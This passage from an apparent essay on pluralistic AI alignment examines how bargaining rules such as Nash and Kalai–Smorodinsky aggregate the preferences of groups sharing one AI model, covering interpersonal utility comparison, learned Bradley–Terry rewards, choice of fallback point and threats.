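A person torn between moral theories needs only her own agreement. *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, by Barrett and Schmidt (2024), connects her problem with public reason liberalism, the view that political rules must be justifiable to the people who live under them. Groups that share an AI model are closer to the political case. If A's utilities count double, the sum selects X, but B has no reason to accept X because it gives B only what B would get by refusing.

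Putting the groups on a common scale doesn't solve this. The next table compares the weighted Nash solution with the sum of utilities when every group has the same utility range and is weighted by membership. Outcomes are in the original units.

| A's share of members | Sum with equal ranges | Weighted Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (0, 6) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| 50% | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| 75% | (10, 0) | (7.5, 2.5) |
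| 90% | (10, 0) | (9, 1) |

Once A has more than 62.5 per cent of the members, maximising the sum of utilities gives B nothing. This may be acceptable when a single person is weighing moral theories, but a group that gets nothing can complain and leave, which a theory cannot do.

Among real groups, the case for adding up utilities is strongest when they can pay each other freely and value money at a constant rate. Suppose both groups measure utility in thousands of dollars and A's numbers are doubled, so that X is worth 20 to A and Y is worth 12 to A and 4 to B. If A gets X and pays B 6, the groups end up with (14, 6), which both prefer to Y. Under these conditions, every efficient agreement includes the policy with the largest total, and the bargaining rules differ only in the payments they recommend. The argument is weaker for a dispute about how an AI model should discuss abortion, where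 many people would refuse to take money for giving way.

The argument about coin tosses applies only partly here. A single permanent draw, as in Critch's machine, would give the losing group a strong reason to withdraw afterwards. Dividing conversations between X and Z is a real compromise, because both groups get something from the agreement every day.

### Which compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested the two rules on the public. Participants imagined a local health department asking for their views on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. In one example, the first proposal cut the cost of a visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others. The second cut it by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and the third cut it by $51 for everyone. The second has the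 largest sum, $203 against $153 for the third, but the third has by far the largest product.

The researchers avoided hand-picking cases by allowing only benefits of 1, 51 and 101 and drawing 18 scenarios at random from the 162 on which the rules disagreed. They also included cases on which the rules agreed, to check that people understood the task. There were four groups of 102 participants, which differed in the charts they saw. The area chart represented the sum as the total area of a proposal's bars, and the volume chart represented the product as the volume of a box.

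| Charts shown | Chose the largest product (rules disagree) | Chose the largest sum (rules disagree) | Chose the option both rules favour (rules agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

The product did best with the area chart, although that chart should have helped the sum if it helped either rule. The charts seem to have worked mainly by making the numbers easier to understand. Without them, 42 per cent of people's choices matched the option that both rules favoured, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

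People also preferred the product to maximising the smallest benefit, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality wherever that sum gave a different answer. Earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues review found that people preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst off, so not all the evidence counts against utilitarianism.

These results don't refute adding up utilities either, because the study added up dollars, minutes, days and years instead. If the first $51 off a medical bill matters more to a patient than the next $50, a utilitarian could also choose $51 for everyone. Maximising the product of benefits is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so participants who added up utilities with steeply diminishing returns would have given the same answers as those who multiplied benefits. The wording may also have affected the answers, since participants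 were asked for the "best compromise" and not for the best policy.

The same researchers ran the test on language models available in 2023 and early 2024, so the results are now of historical interest only. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But on the cases built from 1, 51 and 101, where the rules agreed, it did better than guessing only if the prompt described the volume calculation.

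A survey like this can indicate which rule a developer could more easily defend in public, which matters when an agreement depends on people's willingness to accept it. But it can't establish which rule is right. The participants were American adults judging other people's health care, with nothing of their own at stake, and a group that expects to lose under the product rule deserves a better reason to accept it than its popularity.

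## Does scale invariance avoid comparing people's utilities?

Economists often defend the Nash rule as neutral. Adding up utilities trades one party's satisfaction against another's, whereas the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select the same policy whatever units the parties use. The graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory*, by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, concludes that a solution of this kind "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities". If so, an arbitrator can recommend policy Y to groups A and B without judging whose satisfaction matters more.

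As the textbook says, the arbitrator can find the Nash solution from the menu, the fallback and each group's choices among lotteries, without knowing how A's units of utility compare with B's. But the outcome can still imply an exchange rate between those units, and anyone who recommends the outcome as fair, rather than only predicting it, has to defend that rate as fair too.

### The rates behind the outcomes

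The egalitarian solution and the outcome with the largest sum of utilities usually differ, and both depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. John Harsanyi showed in 1959 that the units can always be chosen so that the two coincide, and Lloyd Shapley published a slightly more general result in 1969. They coincide at the Nash solution, which Rachmilevitch uses to connect rules that compare people's utilities with rules that don't.

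In the running example, we get the right units by dividing A's utilities by 6 and B's by 4, as in Nash's proof. Y becomes (1, 1), which gives both parties equal gains and has the largest sum, 2, compared with 1.67 for X and 1.5 for Z. Someone who believed that 6 units for A matter exactly as much as 4 for B could therefore choose Y by equalising gains or by maximising their sum, without Nash's rule. An arbitrator who recommends Y because it has the largest product acts as if that belief were true.

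The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats 10 units for A as equal to 6 for B. If utilities are rescaled so that each group's best outcome is a gain of 1, each group gains 0.625 and falls 0.375 short of its best, so equalizing gains also equalizes losses. The gains total 1.25, slightly less than the 1.27 under Y.

These rates depend on the menu and the fallback. The table shows how many of A's units each rule treats as equal to one of B's.

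| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Y is unavailable | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| The developer adds a stronger X, worth 12 to A and 0 to B | 1.5 | 2 |
| The present model is worth 2 to A instead of 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second and third rows, everyone's preferences and need for a better model are the same as before. Yet one of the rates changes in each case because a policy has been removed from the options or added to them. Conversely, a real difference in need can leave the outcome unchanged. If B's gains mattered only a tenth as much as the table of utilities suggests, the Nash rule would still select Y, and would then equate 6 units for A with 0.4 for B.

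In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) make the hidden comparison easier to judge. They call a set of utilities comparable if some change in outcomes, described without reference to anyone's preferences, raises every utility by the same amount. If everyone values money at a constant rate, an extra dollar is such a change. For lotteries, they show that several familiar rules add up comparable utilities and differ only in the change they use as the common unit. Harsanyi's weighted sum uses a fixed shift of probability towards outcomes that everyone likes better, and each choice of shift gives a different set of weights. The Nash rule uses a proportional move away from the worst outcome.

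To see what the Nash unit means, suppose the groups agree on Y but the developer is only 50 per cent likely to build it. Raising that chance to 55 per cent raises A's expected gain from 3 to 3.3 and B's from 2 to 2.2. Both gains grow by a tenth, so their logarithms, which the Nash rule adds, rise by the same amount. The rule therefore counts a better chance of escaping the fallback as an equal benefit to every group, even if one can easily live with the fallback and another finds it unbearable.

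Caradonna and Raines also prove that, when preferences are varied enough, the only possible common units for lotteries are fixed shifts, proportional moves and combinations of the two. They do not claim that the resulting numbers measure how satisfied anybody feels. Their theory also does not select a unit, and they write that choosing one takes further economic or moral considerations. An arbitrator who uses a scale-invariant solution therefore still relies on an exchange rate between people's utilities, which the bargaining problem determines.

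### Comparing the shapes of utility functions

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* attacks the textbook claim from another direction. Suppose two people divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. The first values every dollar equally, while the second's utility is the square root of the amount received. If the first gets x dollars, the Nash product is

x × √(100 − x)

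which is largest when x is about 66.67. Against somebody else who valued every dollar equally, the first person would have received only $50. What the first person gets therefore depends on how quickly the other person's utility levels off.

According to the article, the Nash rule doesn't compare how happy two people are or how much each would gain from an extra slice of cake. It does compare how much a second slice would add to each person's gain, relative to their gain from the first. At the Nash solution, a little more cake would add the same fraction to each person's total gain so far. Changing the zero or unit of either person's utility doesn't affect this fraction, but replacing one person with another whose utility has a different shape changes it, and so changes the division.

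A defender of the textbook could correctly answer that each fraction describes one person, so the rule never directly compares one person's utility with another's. But this defends only a narrower version of the textbook's claim. If the rule gives somebody two thirds of the money because of how two utility curves differ, an arbitrator still has to explain why the difference matters. The article extends its argument to any rule that equates a quantity across people when that quantity depends on their utility functions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which equates people's fractions of their largest possible gains, gives the first person $61.80, so its result also depends on the curves.

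### Why the bolder party gets more

A utility function that levels off quickly also indicates risk aversion. The second person in the example would take $25 for certain over anything less than an even chance of the full $100, while the first would take the even chance. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two parties bargain over riskless outcomes under either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, making one more risk-averse never hurts the other and often helps.

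Something similar can happen to the groups that share an AI model. At present, A would give up Y only for at least a 60 per cent chance of X. If A's members would accept a 40 per cent chance instead, Y would be worth 4 to A, and the Nash solution would move from Y alone to a mixture that uses X in one case out of six. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would increase its use of X from 6 to 21 per cent of cases. B would lose under both rules only because A had become more willing to take risks.

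This makes sense as a prediction, because each refusal in a negotiation risks a breakdown, and a party that minds the risk less can hold out for more. It is much harder to defend as justice. A poor person for whom the first $20 buys a week's food will usually have a more sharply curved utility for money than a rich person, and the rule gives the poor person less for that reason. According to the Institute's article, there is no obvious reason why a fair division should reward a taste for risk.

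The problem is worse because the utilities don't separate willingness to take risks from strength of preference. A might value Y at 4 because its members enjoy gambling, or because Y satisfies them much less than X. The second is a far better reason to give A more of X, but A's choices among lotteries would be the same in both cases.

Caution can also work in a party's favour. Roth and Rothblum, in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (1982), studied agreements that might leave somebody worse off than no agreement at all. A cautious party needs better terms to accept that risk. For example, suppose the only alternatives to the present model are Z and a new policy V, which is worth 10 to A and −2 to B. The Nash solution uses V in 37.5 per cent of cases and Z in the rest. If B becomes more cautious, so that V is worth −6 to it on a scale where Z is still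 worth 6, the share of V falls to 25 per cent.

Whether being cautious helps a group therefore depends on whether some group would like any of the available policies less than the fallback. This will often be the case in disputes about AI, since one group's favourite model may be one that another group wishes nobody had built. The same rule compensates people who dread such an outcome and rewards people who like to gamble, but the compensation is easier to justify.

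However, the shape of a utility function is sometimes a reasonable guide to fairness. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) consider drivers who compete every day for a fast lane. Two drivers have the same urgency on average, but one is in a hurry most days, while the other is in a hurry only occasionally, when much more is at stake. Elokda and colleagues would let the second driver go first on those rare days, and they recommend maximising the product of the drivers' long-run gains because it does this. This rule compares each driver's need today with that driver's own need on other days. That seems fair because it concerns when people need something, whereas the square-root example concerns their attitude to risk. The mathematics of the Nash rule is the same in both cases.

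### Declining to judge whose satisfaction counts more

Rachmilevitch accepts that people's utilities may be comparable and defends scale invariance anyway. In bargaining theory, the parties are normally fixed and only the units of their utilities change. Rachmilevitch instead assumes that each bargaining problem has its own parties and that their utilities measure how much they would actually pay. Two problems that differ only in scale then involve different people, one of whom cares more or has more money to spend. Scale invariance requires the same division in both problems, on the moral principle that what you get should not depend on how much the other party is willing to pay.

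Scale invariance can also be read as a way of handling bad luck. Suppose that after the agreement there is a 50 per cent chance that B's members will lose access to the model, which halves all of B's expected gains. Maximising the sum of utilities would now select X, so B would get a worse policy as well as the risk of losing access. The egalitarian solution would compensate B by using Z in four sevenths of cases instead of a quarter, which would leave A worse off. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would keep the policies they had before, so neither group's risk would change the policy that the other gets.

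This reading treats ignoring intensity as a deliberate choice, which is more candid than saying that no comparison takes place. Ignoring intensity is attractive where intensity reflects wealth or luck. It is much less attractive if, for example, B's members care ten times as much because they use the model for medical questions, while A's members use it for crosswords. An arbitrator who knew this and still ignored intensity would need a reason beyond fairness between rich and poor.

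Mariotti has a stronger reply in *Fair Bargains*, which assumes that there is a fact about whose gain is larger, but that an arbitrator can seldom discover it. The arbitrator should then at least avoid decisions that would look indefensible if the fact came to light. Mariotti tests decisions against a weak standard of justice named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. An outcome fails the test if another feasible outcome gives both parties more, or would do so if the parties swapped places in it.

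The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail this test in the running example. Suppose one unit for A is really worth 0.63 units for B. On B's scale, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome of (6.25, 3.75) is worth 3.94 to A and 3.75 to B, while Y is worth 3.78 to A and 4 to B. Anyone who doesn't care which group gains more should prefer Y, because both its larger gain (4 against 3.94) and its smaller gain (3.78 against 3.75) are higher.

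Whatever the true scale turns out to be, no feasible outcome beats the Nash solution, even after the parties' gains are exchanged. Exchanging the gains leaves their product unchanged, so an outcome that beat the Nash solution would need a larger product, and no feasible outcome has one. Mariotti proves that no other scale-invariant rule has this property. The proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most disputed of Nash's axioms. A version of the theorem also holds for finite menus, which is useful to a developer who can't mix policies.

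This is probably the best argument for using the Nash rule when we don't know how the parties' utility units compare, though the guarantee is modest. In the example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome fails the test only if A's unit is worth between 0.6 and about 0.65 of B's. An outcome can also pass the test and still be far from the one a better-informed arbitrator would choose. Rachmilevitch has a related result for two parties. Among continuous scale-invariant rules, only Nash's always gives each party at least the smaller of what it would get from the largest sum of utilities and from equal gains. With three or more parties, no scale-invariant rule can guarantee this.

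Caradonna and Raines show that measuring everybody's utility in money can fail to make utilities comparable, even when everybody faces the same prices. In their example, three households buy two goods, and the government can raise the same revenue by taxing either. When each household's loss is valued in money at a single set of reference prices, the losses total 1.55 for a tax on the first good and 1.31 for a tax on the second, so the second tax looks better. But these money measures have no common unit in their sense. With utilities that have a common unit, the losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, and the first tax is better. An explicit comparison can therefore go wrong too, and an arbitrator who distrusts all the available scales has some reason to prefer a rule that doesn't need one.

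### How the fallback gets around an impossibility theorem

Doubts about comparing utilities led to one of the best-known results in economics. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951, in a passage that *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) sets against Harsanyi's later defence of utilitarianism, that such comparisons have "no meaning". Arrow asked how a society could rank its options using only each person's order of preference. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states the answer. With three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking meets all three of these conditions:

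- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

The second condition, Arrow's, is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it restricts the information a rule may use to rank two options, whereas Nash's axiom concerns which option a rule selects after some options are removed.

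Bargaining theory uses more information than orders of preference, since lotteries show how large one of a party's gains is relative to another. Sen proved that this extra information doesn't remove Arrow's impossibility as long as each person's utility has its own zero and unit. If A's utilities for policies X and Y are 10 and 6, a new zero and unit can turn them into 1 and 0, 1,000 and 999, or any other pair with X ahead, so the two numbers show only that A prefers X. A social ranking of X and Y that may depend only on utilities for X and Y can therefore use only each person's order of preference, as in Arrow's theorem.

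The fallback supplies a third point. A's gain from X over the present model is 10/6 times its gain from Y, and changing the zero or unit of A's utility scale doesn't affect that ratio. The Nash rule ranks policies by multiplying such ratios. Moving from Y to the mixture worth (7, 3) multiplies A's gain by 7/6 and B's by 3/4. The product is 0.875, which is below 1, so Y ranks higher. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used this idea in 1979 to define a Nash ranking for whole societies, measuring gains from a reference outcome that is bad for everybody.

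Using a reference point means accepting a weaker form of Arrow's second condition, because the ranking of two policies then depends on a third outcome. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which deals with limits on the solar power that households may send to the grid, describes the reference point as a small amount of extra information. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) explain in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* that if nobody's zero or unit of utility is comparable with anybody else's, a continuous ranking that respects unanimous preferences and may refer to one outside outcome must use a weighted product of gains over that outcome.

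This is a real argument for the Nash rule, but it depends on ignorance as much as Mariotti's does. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, list what becomes available once the parties' gains share a unit, as they would if everybody valued money in the same way. The arbitrator can then maximise the sum of

gain^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

for any ρ from zero upwards, replacing the expression with the logarithm of the gain when ρ is 1. The number ρ measures dislike of inequality. At ρ = 0 the formula gives the plain sum, at ρ = 1 the Nash rule, and as ρ grows without limit it approaches the rule that maximises the smallest gain. With a common unit, the Nash rule is one choice among many. Without one, it is the only choice left.

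The extra information also depends on the choice of reference, which Shilov and colleagues note could be the status quo, an outside option, a minimum level of service or some baseline allocation. Each gives different gains and therefore a different implied exchange rate, as the last row of the first table shows. Shilov and colleagues' traffic model uses the cost at which a traveller would stay at home. There is no equally obvious point at which users of an AI model would stop using it.

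### The scale of a learned reward

In practice nobody asks the users of an AI model to choose among lotteries. Developers usually fit rewards to people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that people prefer the first answer to the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, they choose that answer 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. These percentages depend only on the difference between the rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary.

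The unit measures the size of a preference relative to the noise in people's choices, so it isn't a fixed amount of utility, even though a difference of 1 always corresponds to choosing one answer over the other 73 per cent of the time. If a group's utilities for two answers differ by 6 and the noise has a scale of 2, the model learns a difference of 3. If the noise has a scale of 4, perhaps because the raters are tired or the instructions are unclear, it learns 1.5.

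Suppose A's raters have a noise scale of 2 and B's a scale of 4, and that the comparisons otherwise recover each group's preferences perfectly. The learned rewards for X, Y and Z, measured from the present model, are 5, 3 and 0 for A and 0, 1 and 1.5 for B. This has the same effect as doubling A's utilities. Adding the two groups' rewards now selects X. The egalitarian solution cuts A's utility from 4.5 to 2.57 in the original units, because A's raters were more careful. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't change.

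There is a strong practical argument for scale invariance when rewards are learned. Without it, a group's influence can depend on how attentive its raters were, which is hard to defend. Elokda and colleagues add that a rule that responds to scale gives people a reason to exaggerate theirs, although groups can misreport other things too.

A developer who wants to add up or equalise groups' rewards must first put them on a common scale, and every way of doing so requires an assumption. Using the rewards as they are assumes that all groups choose with the same amount of noise. Rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the step from its worst answer to its best matters equally to every group. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, gives an axiomatic defence of adding up utilities after such a rescaling. But an extreme option,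 such as an offensive answer that only one group finds intolerable, can distort these scales too.

Rescaling also gives a nearly indifferent group full weight. Suppose one group picks its favourite of two answers 99 per cent of the time and another picks its own favourite 52 per cent of the time. After rescaling, both groups' preferences run from 0 to 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules have the same effect because they ignore scale. Equal weight is right if the second group cares deeply and its raters were careless, but wrong if its members hardly mind which answer they get. Comparison data alone can't distinguish these cases.

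It is also doubtful that learned rewards are utilities in Nash's sense. A lottery-based utility measures what chance of a better outcome someone would accept in place of a certain one. A learned reward measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, and the two can differ. If 99 per cent of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the difference in reward is about 4.6. If 70 per cent prefer one way of discussing abortion to another, the difference is about 0.85. Few people would accept a worse discussion of abortion to avoid an occasional spelling mistake, but a model trained on these rewards would make that trade.

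Scale invariance does not protect against this error, because the error changes the relative sizes of a single group's gains. Disagreement within a group can cause the same kind of error. Suppose every member of B prefers Y to the present model by 2 units. Half prefer Z to Y by 4 units, and the other half prefer Y to Z by 2. B's average gain over the present model is then 2 units from Y and 3 from Z, the same ratio as in the running example. If the noise has a scale of 1 and the raters compare only these two pairs, B's members choose Z over Y about 55 per cent of the time, and the model fitted to their choices puts Z only 0.2 units above Y. The estimated gain from Y is therefore 91 per cent of the gain from Z, instead of 67 per cent.

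If the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule were applied to that reward for B and the true utilities for A, it would choose X in about 24 per cent of cases instead of 6 per cent, and B's average utility would fall from 3.75 to about 3.06 on the original scale. The Nash solution would still be Y in this example, but only because Y is such a good compromise that the rule selects it over a wide range of utilities. A developer who wanted utilities of the kind Nash assumed would have to ask each group about lotteries directly.

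## What counts as failure to agree

Even with perfect utilities, the outcome of a bargaining rule depends on what happens if the talks fail. So far, failure has left groups A and B with the present model, worth (0, 0). Suppose instead that A could fall back on a modest model of its own, worth 4 to its members, while B would still get 0. The menu and both groups' preferences are unchanged, but all three rules now give A more.

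| Rule | Outcome from (0, 0) | Outcome from (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 4) | (7, 3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.25, 3.75) | (7.375, 2.625) |
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | (7, 3) |

The Nash product is now (a − 4)b, which is 9 at (7, 3) and 8 at policy Y. The egalitarian solution requires a − 4 = b, and that line meets the frontier at the same point. B does worst under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because A's better fallback also lowers B's ideal from 6 to 4.67, the most B can get while A keeps at least 4. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, a party with little to gain from an agreement has the stronger bargaining position.

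Moving the fallback changes A's utility under the Nash solution by one unit, whereas switching from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky at the old fallback changes it by only a quarter of a unit.

### Six candidates

At least six outcomes could serve as the fallback for groups that share an AI model. In the second row of the table, A relies on the model for its work and would lose 20 units without it, while B would lose nothing. In the last two rows, each group would control half of the conversations if the talks failed.

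| Fallback | Value to (A, B) | Nash outcome | Who gains from this choice | Fact or stipulation | Do bad options shift it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | (0, 0) | (6, 4) | Groups it already suits | Fact, if the developer would keep it | No |
| No model | (−20, 0) | (0, 6) | Groups that can do without one | Fact, if the developer would withdraw it | No |
| A randomly chosen group's favourite | (5, 3) | (6, 4) | Groups whose favourites hurt others | Stipulation, unless a real draw would follow | Only if some group likes them best |
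| Each group's worst efficient outcome | (0, 0) | (6, 4) | Groups whose favourites hurt others | Stipulation | Only if they are efficient |
| Each group's guaranteed minimum | (5, 3) | (6, 4) | Groups that can harm others | Stipulation built from facts | Yes |
| Separate models | (5, 3) | (6, 4) | Groups that can afford a good one | Fact, if each group can run one | Only as threats |

The present model is the natural fallback when a developer is considering a change, and adding a terrible policy to the options doesn't affect it. But it favours whichever groups the developer's earlier decisions favoured. It also depends on the developer's promise to keep the present model if the groups don't agree. If the developer would replace it anyway, the groups are bargaining from a fallback that will never occur.

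People may also judge an agreement against something other than the disagreement point. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a bargain between humanity and the AI systems in use. Its baseline is what humans had before AI, and its disagreement point is lower because humans lose a fraction of that baseline if bargaining fails. Suppose the baseline is 100 and conflict would destroy 40 per cent of it. A bargaining rule would allow an agreement worth 80 to humans, because that is 20 above the disagreement point of 60, even though it is 20 below the baseline.

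Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, whose bargainers are moral theories, have to stipulate a fallback. One of their examples shows how stipulating one can go wrong. A grant-maker is unsure whether animals matter morally and has four applications. Each pair of numbers gives an application's value, first according to a theory that counts all sentient creatures and then according to a theory that counts only humans.

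- Cash transfers to poor communities: (10, 10)
- Leaflets promoting veganism: (20, 0)
- Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals: (15, 9)
- Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals: (−50, 0)

Suppose the fallback is each theory's lowest value among all the applications. Without the rat experiment, the fallback is (10, 0), and the Nash rule with equal weights selects the disease project. Adding the experiment lowers the fallback to (−50, 0), and the rule selects cash transfers. The theory that gives weight to rats does worse because of an application that nobody would fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to use each theory's worst efficient option instead, which keeps the fallback at (10, 0).

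That repair works against options that nobody would choose, but not against extreme favourites. Suppose A comes to favour a policy worth 12 to itself and −6 to B. Among efficient outcomes, the worst for A is then worth 0 to A and the worst for B is worth −6 to B, which gives a fallback of (0, −6). A fair draw between the two groups' favourites gives a fallback of (6, 0). With either fallback, the Nash solution is (8, 2), so A gains by wanting something that harms B. With the present model as the fallback, the Nash rule would still select Y.

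A random draw does have the advantage that it can reflect the size of each group. If A has three quarters of the members and wins the draw three times in four, the fallback is worth (7.5, 1.5), and even the unweighted Nash rule gives (8, 2).

Separate models can make bargaining unnecessary. In the table, both groups care about everyone's conversations. If each cared only about its own members' conversations, A could use X, B could use Z, and both would get everything they wanted. Bargaining matters when separate models are too expensive or when people care what a model tells other people.

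### A tool in which bargains were rare

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* divides a charitable budget among projects, with delegates representing different moral outlooks. In its version of Nash bargaining, each outlook starts with control of a share of the budget and spends that share separately if bargaining fails. Rethink Priorities says the results closely resemble those of a method in which the outlooks spend their shares without bargaining.

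In a discussion of John's proposal for deep democracy, one of the tool's builders gave as a reason their impression that Nash results were very sensitive to the choice of default and that real bargains were rare under plausible defaults. Most delegates had a project that suited their outlook so well that they preferred their own slice of the budget to any joint plan. Setting the default to a neutral zero produced compromises, but many delegates would rather have kept their slice. The team doesn't seem to have published a test of different defaults, so this remains one builder's impression.

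An example from the same discussion shows how large the effect can be. One outlook is concerned with suffering everywhere, and another only with what happens nearby. Measured from the status quo, the first option gives them gains of 2 and 10, and the second gives gains of 4 and 6. The second option wins because the product of its gains is 24, against 20 for the first. Measured from the worst possible future, the gains are 10,002 and 12 under the first option, and 10,004 and 8 under the second. The first option now wins, with a product of about 120,000 against 80,000. The first outlook's gains are now so large that two more units barely change them in percentage terms.

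Something similar can happen when a developer multiplies learned rewards. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, so *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* adds the same constant to every reward to make them all positive before multiplying them. The paper acknowledges that different constants may lead to different policies. Choosing the constant in effect sets the fallback, an imaginary outcome whose reward is zero after the addition.

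In the earlier example, A's raters were more careful than B's, so X, Y and Z had learned rewards of 5, 3 and 0 for A and 0, 1 and 1.5 for B. When rewards are measured from the present model, the Nash solution is Y. The method, however, must add a constant larger than any learned reward. If it adds 6, the products are 11 × 6 = 66 for X, 9 × 7 = 63 for Y and 6 × 7.5 = 45 for Z. The method therefore chooses X, which is no better for B than the present model.

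When the imaginary fallback is far worse than every real option, maximizing the product of gains is almost the same as maximizing their sum. The result then depends again on the units of each group's rewards, because the constant used for the fallback stays the same when one group's rewards double. Subtracting each group's reward for the actual fallback avoids this, as it does for max-min training, as long as the developer excludes policies that give any group less than its fallback reward.

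### Threats

If the parties can choose what they will do when talks fail, they can choose actions that hurt each other. Nash added this possibility to his theory in 1953. Each side first commits to a threat, the two threats determine the outcome if they don't agree, and the ordinary Nash solution is then calculated from that outcome.

Suppose again that, without an agreement, each group would control half of the conversations. If A would use X in its half and B would use Z in its own, the fallback is (5, 3) and the groups agree on Y. Now add a policy that insults A's members, worth −30 to A and 0 to B. If B commits to using that policy in its half, the fallback becomes (−10, 0) and the Nash solution moves to (4, 4.67). A loses 2 units and B gains two thirds of a unit, although nobody uses the insulting policy.

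If B carried out the threat, it would lose the 3 units it could have had from Z, so it would have reason to back down once the talks failed. The threat works only if A believes B has committed itself to carrying it out. Software may make such commitments easier, since a group could program a system in advance to carry out the threat. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous Diffractor looks for fallback points that depend less on threats but treats the problem as open.

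If the fallback gives each group its guaranteed minimum, the most it can secure when the others do their worst, the insulting policy becomes a more effective threat. A can guarantee itself only −10, while B can still guarantee itself 3. From (−10, 3) the Nash rule selects Z, which leaves A with 0. This fallback combines two situations that can't occur together, because B would have to use Z and the insulting policy in the same conversations. B therefore benefits from the threat without giving up anything to make it.

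An arbitrator who wants to discourage threats should set the fallback, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, without considering how they could harm each other. Keeping the current AI model as the fallback meets this condition if no group can make that model worse.

### Sen's worker

Even a fallback that nobody manipulates can be unjust. The Institute for New Economic Thinking repeats a 1970 example from Amartya Sen. Where many people are out of work, a worker may accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. A bargaining rule measures gains relative to that alternative, whether or not it is fair.

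Suppose a day's work produces $100, the worker has no other income, and the employer could make $80 by hiring somebody else. Together they gain only $20 by agreeing. If both value money at a constant rate, all three rules divide the $20 equally, so the worker gets $10. If the worker had a guaranteed income of $40 and the employer couldn't find a replacement, the same rules would give the worker $70. The rules treat both parties alike in each case, but in the first they preserve an unfairness that existed before the bargaining.

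Group A is in a similar position when the fallback is no model. Because A depends on the model and B doesn't, the Nash rule selects Z, which A considers no better than the present model. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule hurts A less, giving (3.75, 4.75), because A's dependence also increases its largest possible gain. Under both rules, A does worse than if the present model were the fallback.

The usual reply to Sen is that nobody has a reason to accept a result based on a fairer but imaginary fallback. Suppose A can get 7 from its own model without a deal. An arbitrator who thinks this advantage is undeserved might calculate from (0, 0) and recommend Y. But Y gives A only 6, so A leaves and B ends up with 0. If the arbitrator had used the real fallback of (7, 0), the Nash solution would have been (8.5, 1.5), and B would have got 1.5 instead of 0.

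The reply is correct about what A will accept, but that doesn't mean the arbitrator must measure gains from A's real fallback. The arbitrator could measure them from (0, 0) and consider only outcomes that give A at least 7. The largest product is then at (7, 3), which gives B twice as much as before. A is no better off than it would be alone, so the arbitrator might have to offer it slightly more to get its consent. With this compromise, the arbitrator can no longer claim that the outcome is what the groups would have reached by haggling, but it corrects for an unjust fallback as far as A's power to leave allows.

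### A developer that needs no agreement

The reply to Sen also holds only if the groups can refuse. If a company can release a model without anyone's consent, the real fallback is whatever the company would release. Suppose it would release X, so that the fallback is (10, 0). No feasible outcome gives A more than 10, and any outcome that gives B more than 0 gives A less than 10, so every bargaining rule selects X.

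A developer can also steer the outcome less openly. If it wants (8, 2), it can announce a fallback worth (6, 0), and both the Nash and the egalitarian rules will then give (8, 2). Because each group gains 2 units over the announced fallback, the result looks even-handed.

If the developer wants the groups to have real influence, it needs to make a binding commitment to a fallback before it learns what they want. It should also say whether the fallback will change as its models improve. Without such a commitment, the groups are giving advice, which the bargaining rule combines. This may still be worthwhile, but refusing would change nothing, so the argument that everyone has reason to accept the result no longer applies. The developer then has little justification for keeping an unfair starting point.

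### Language models with a veto

The parties may fail to find an agreement that improves on the fallback, even when everyone knows the fallback and can insist on it. This often happened in Ali's games between language models. Still, in the games played by GPT-4.1, requiring unanimity instead of a majority raised the worst-off group's payoff by about 5 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100.

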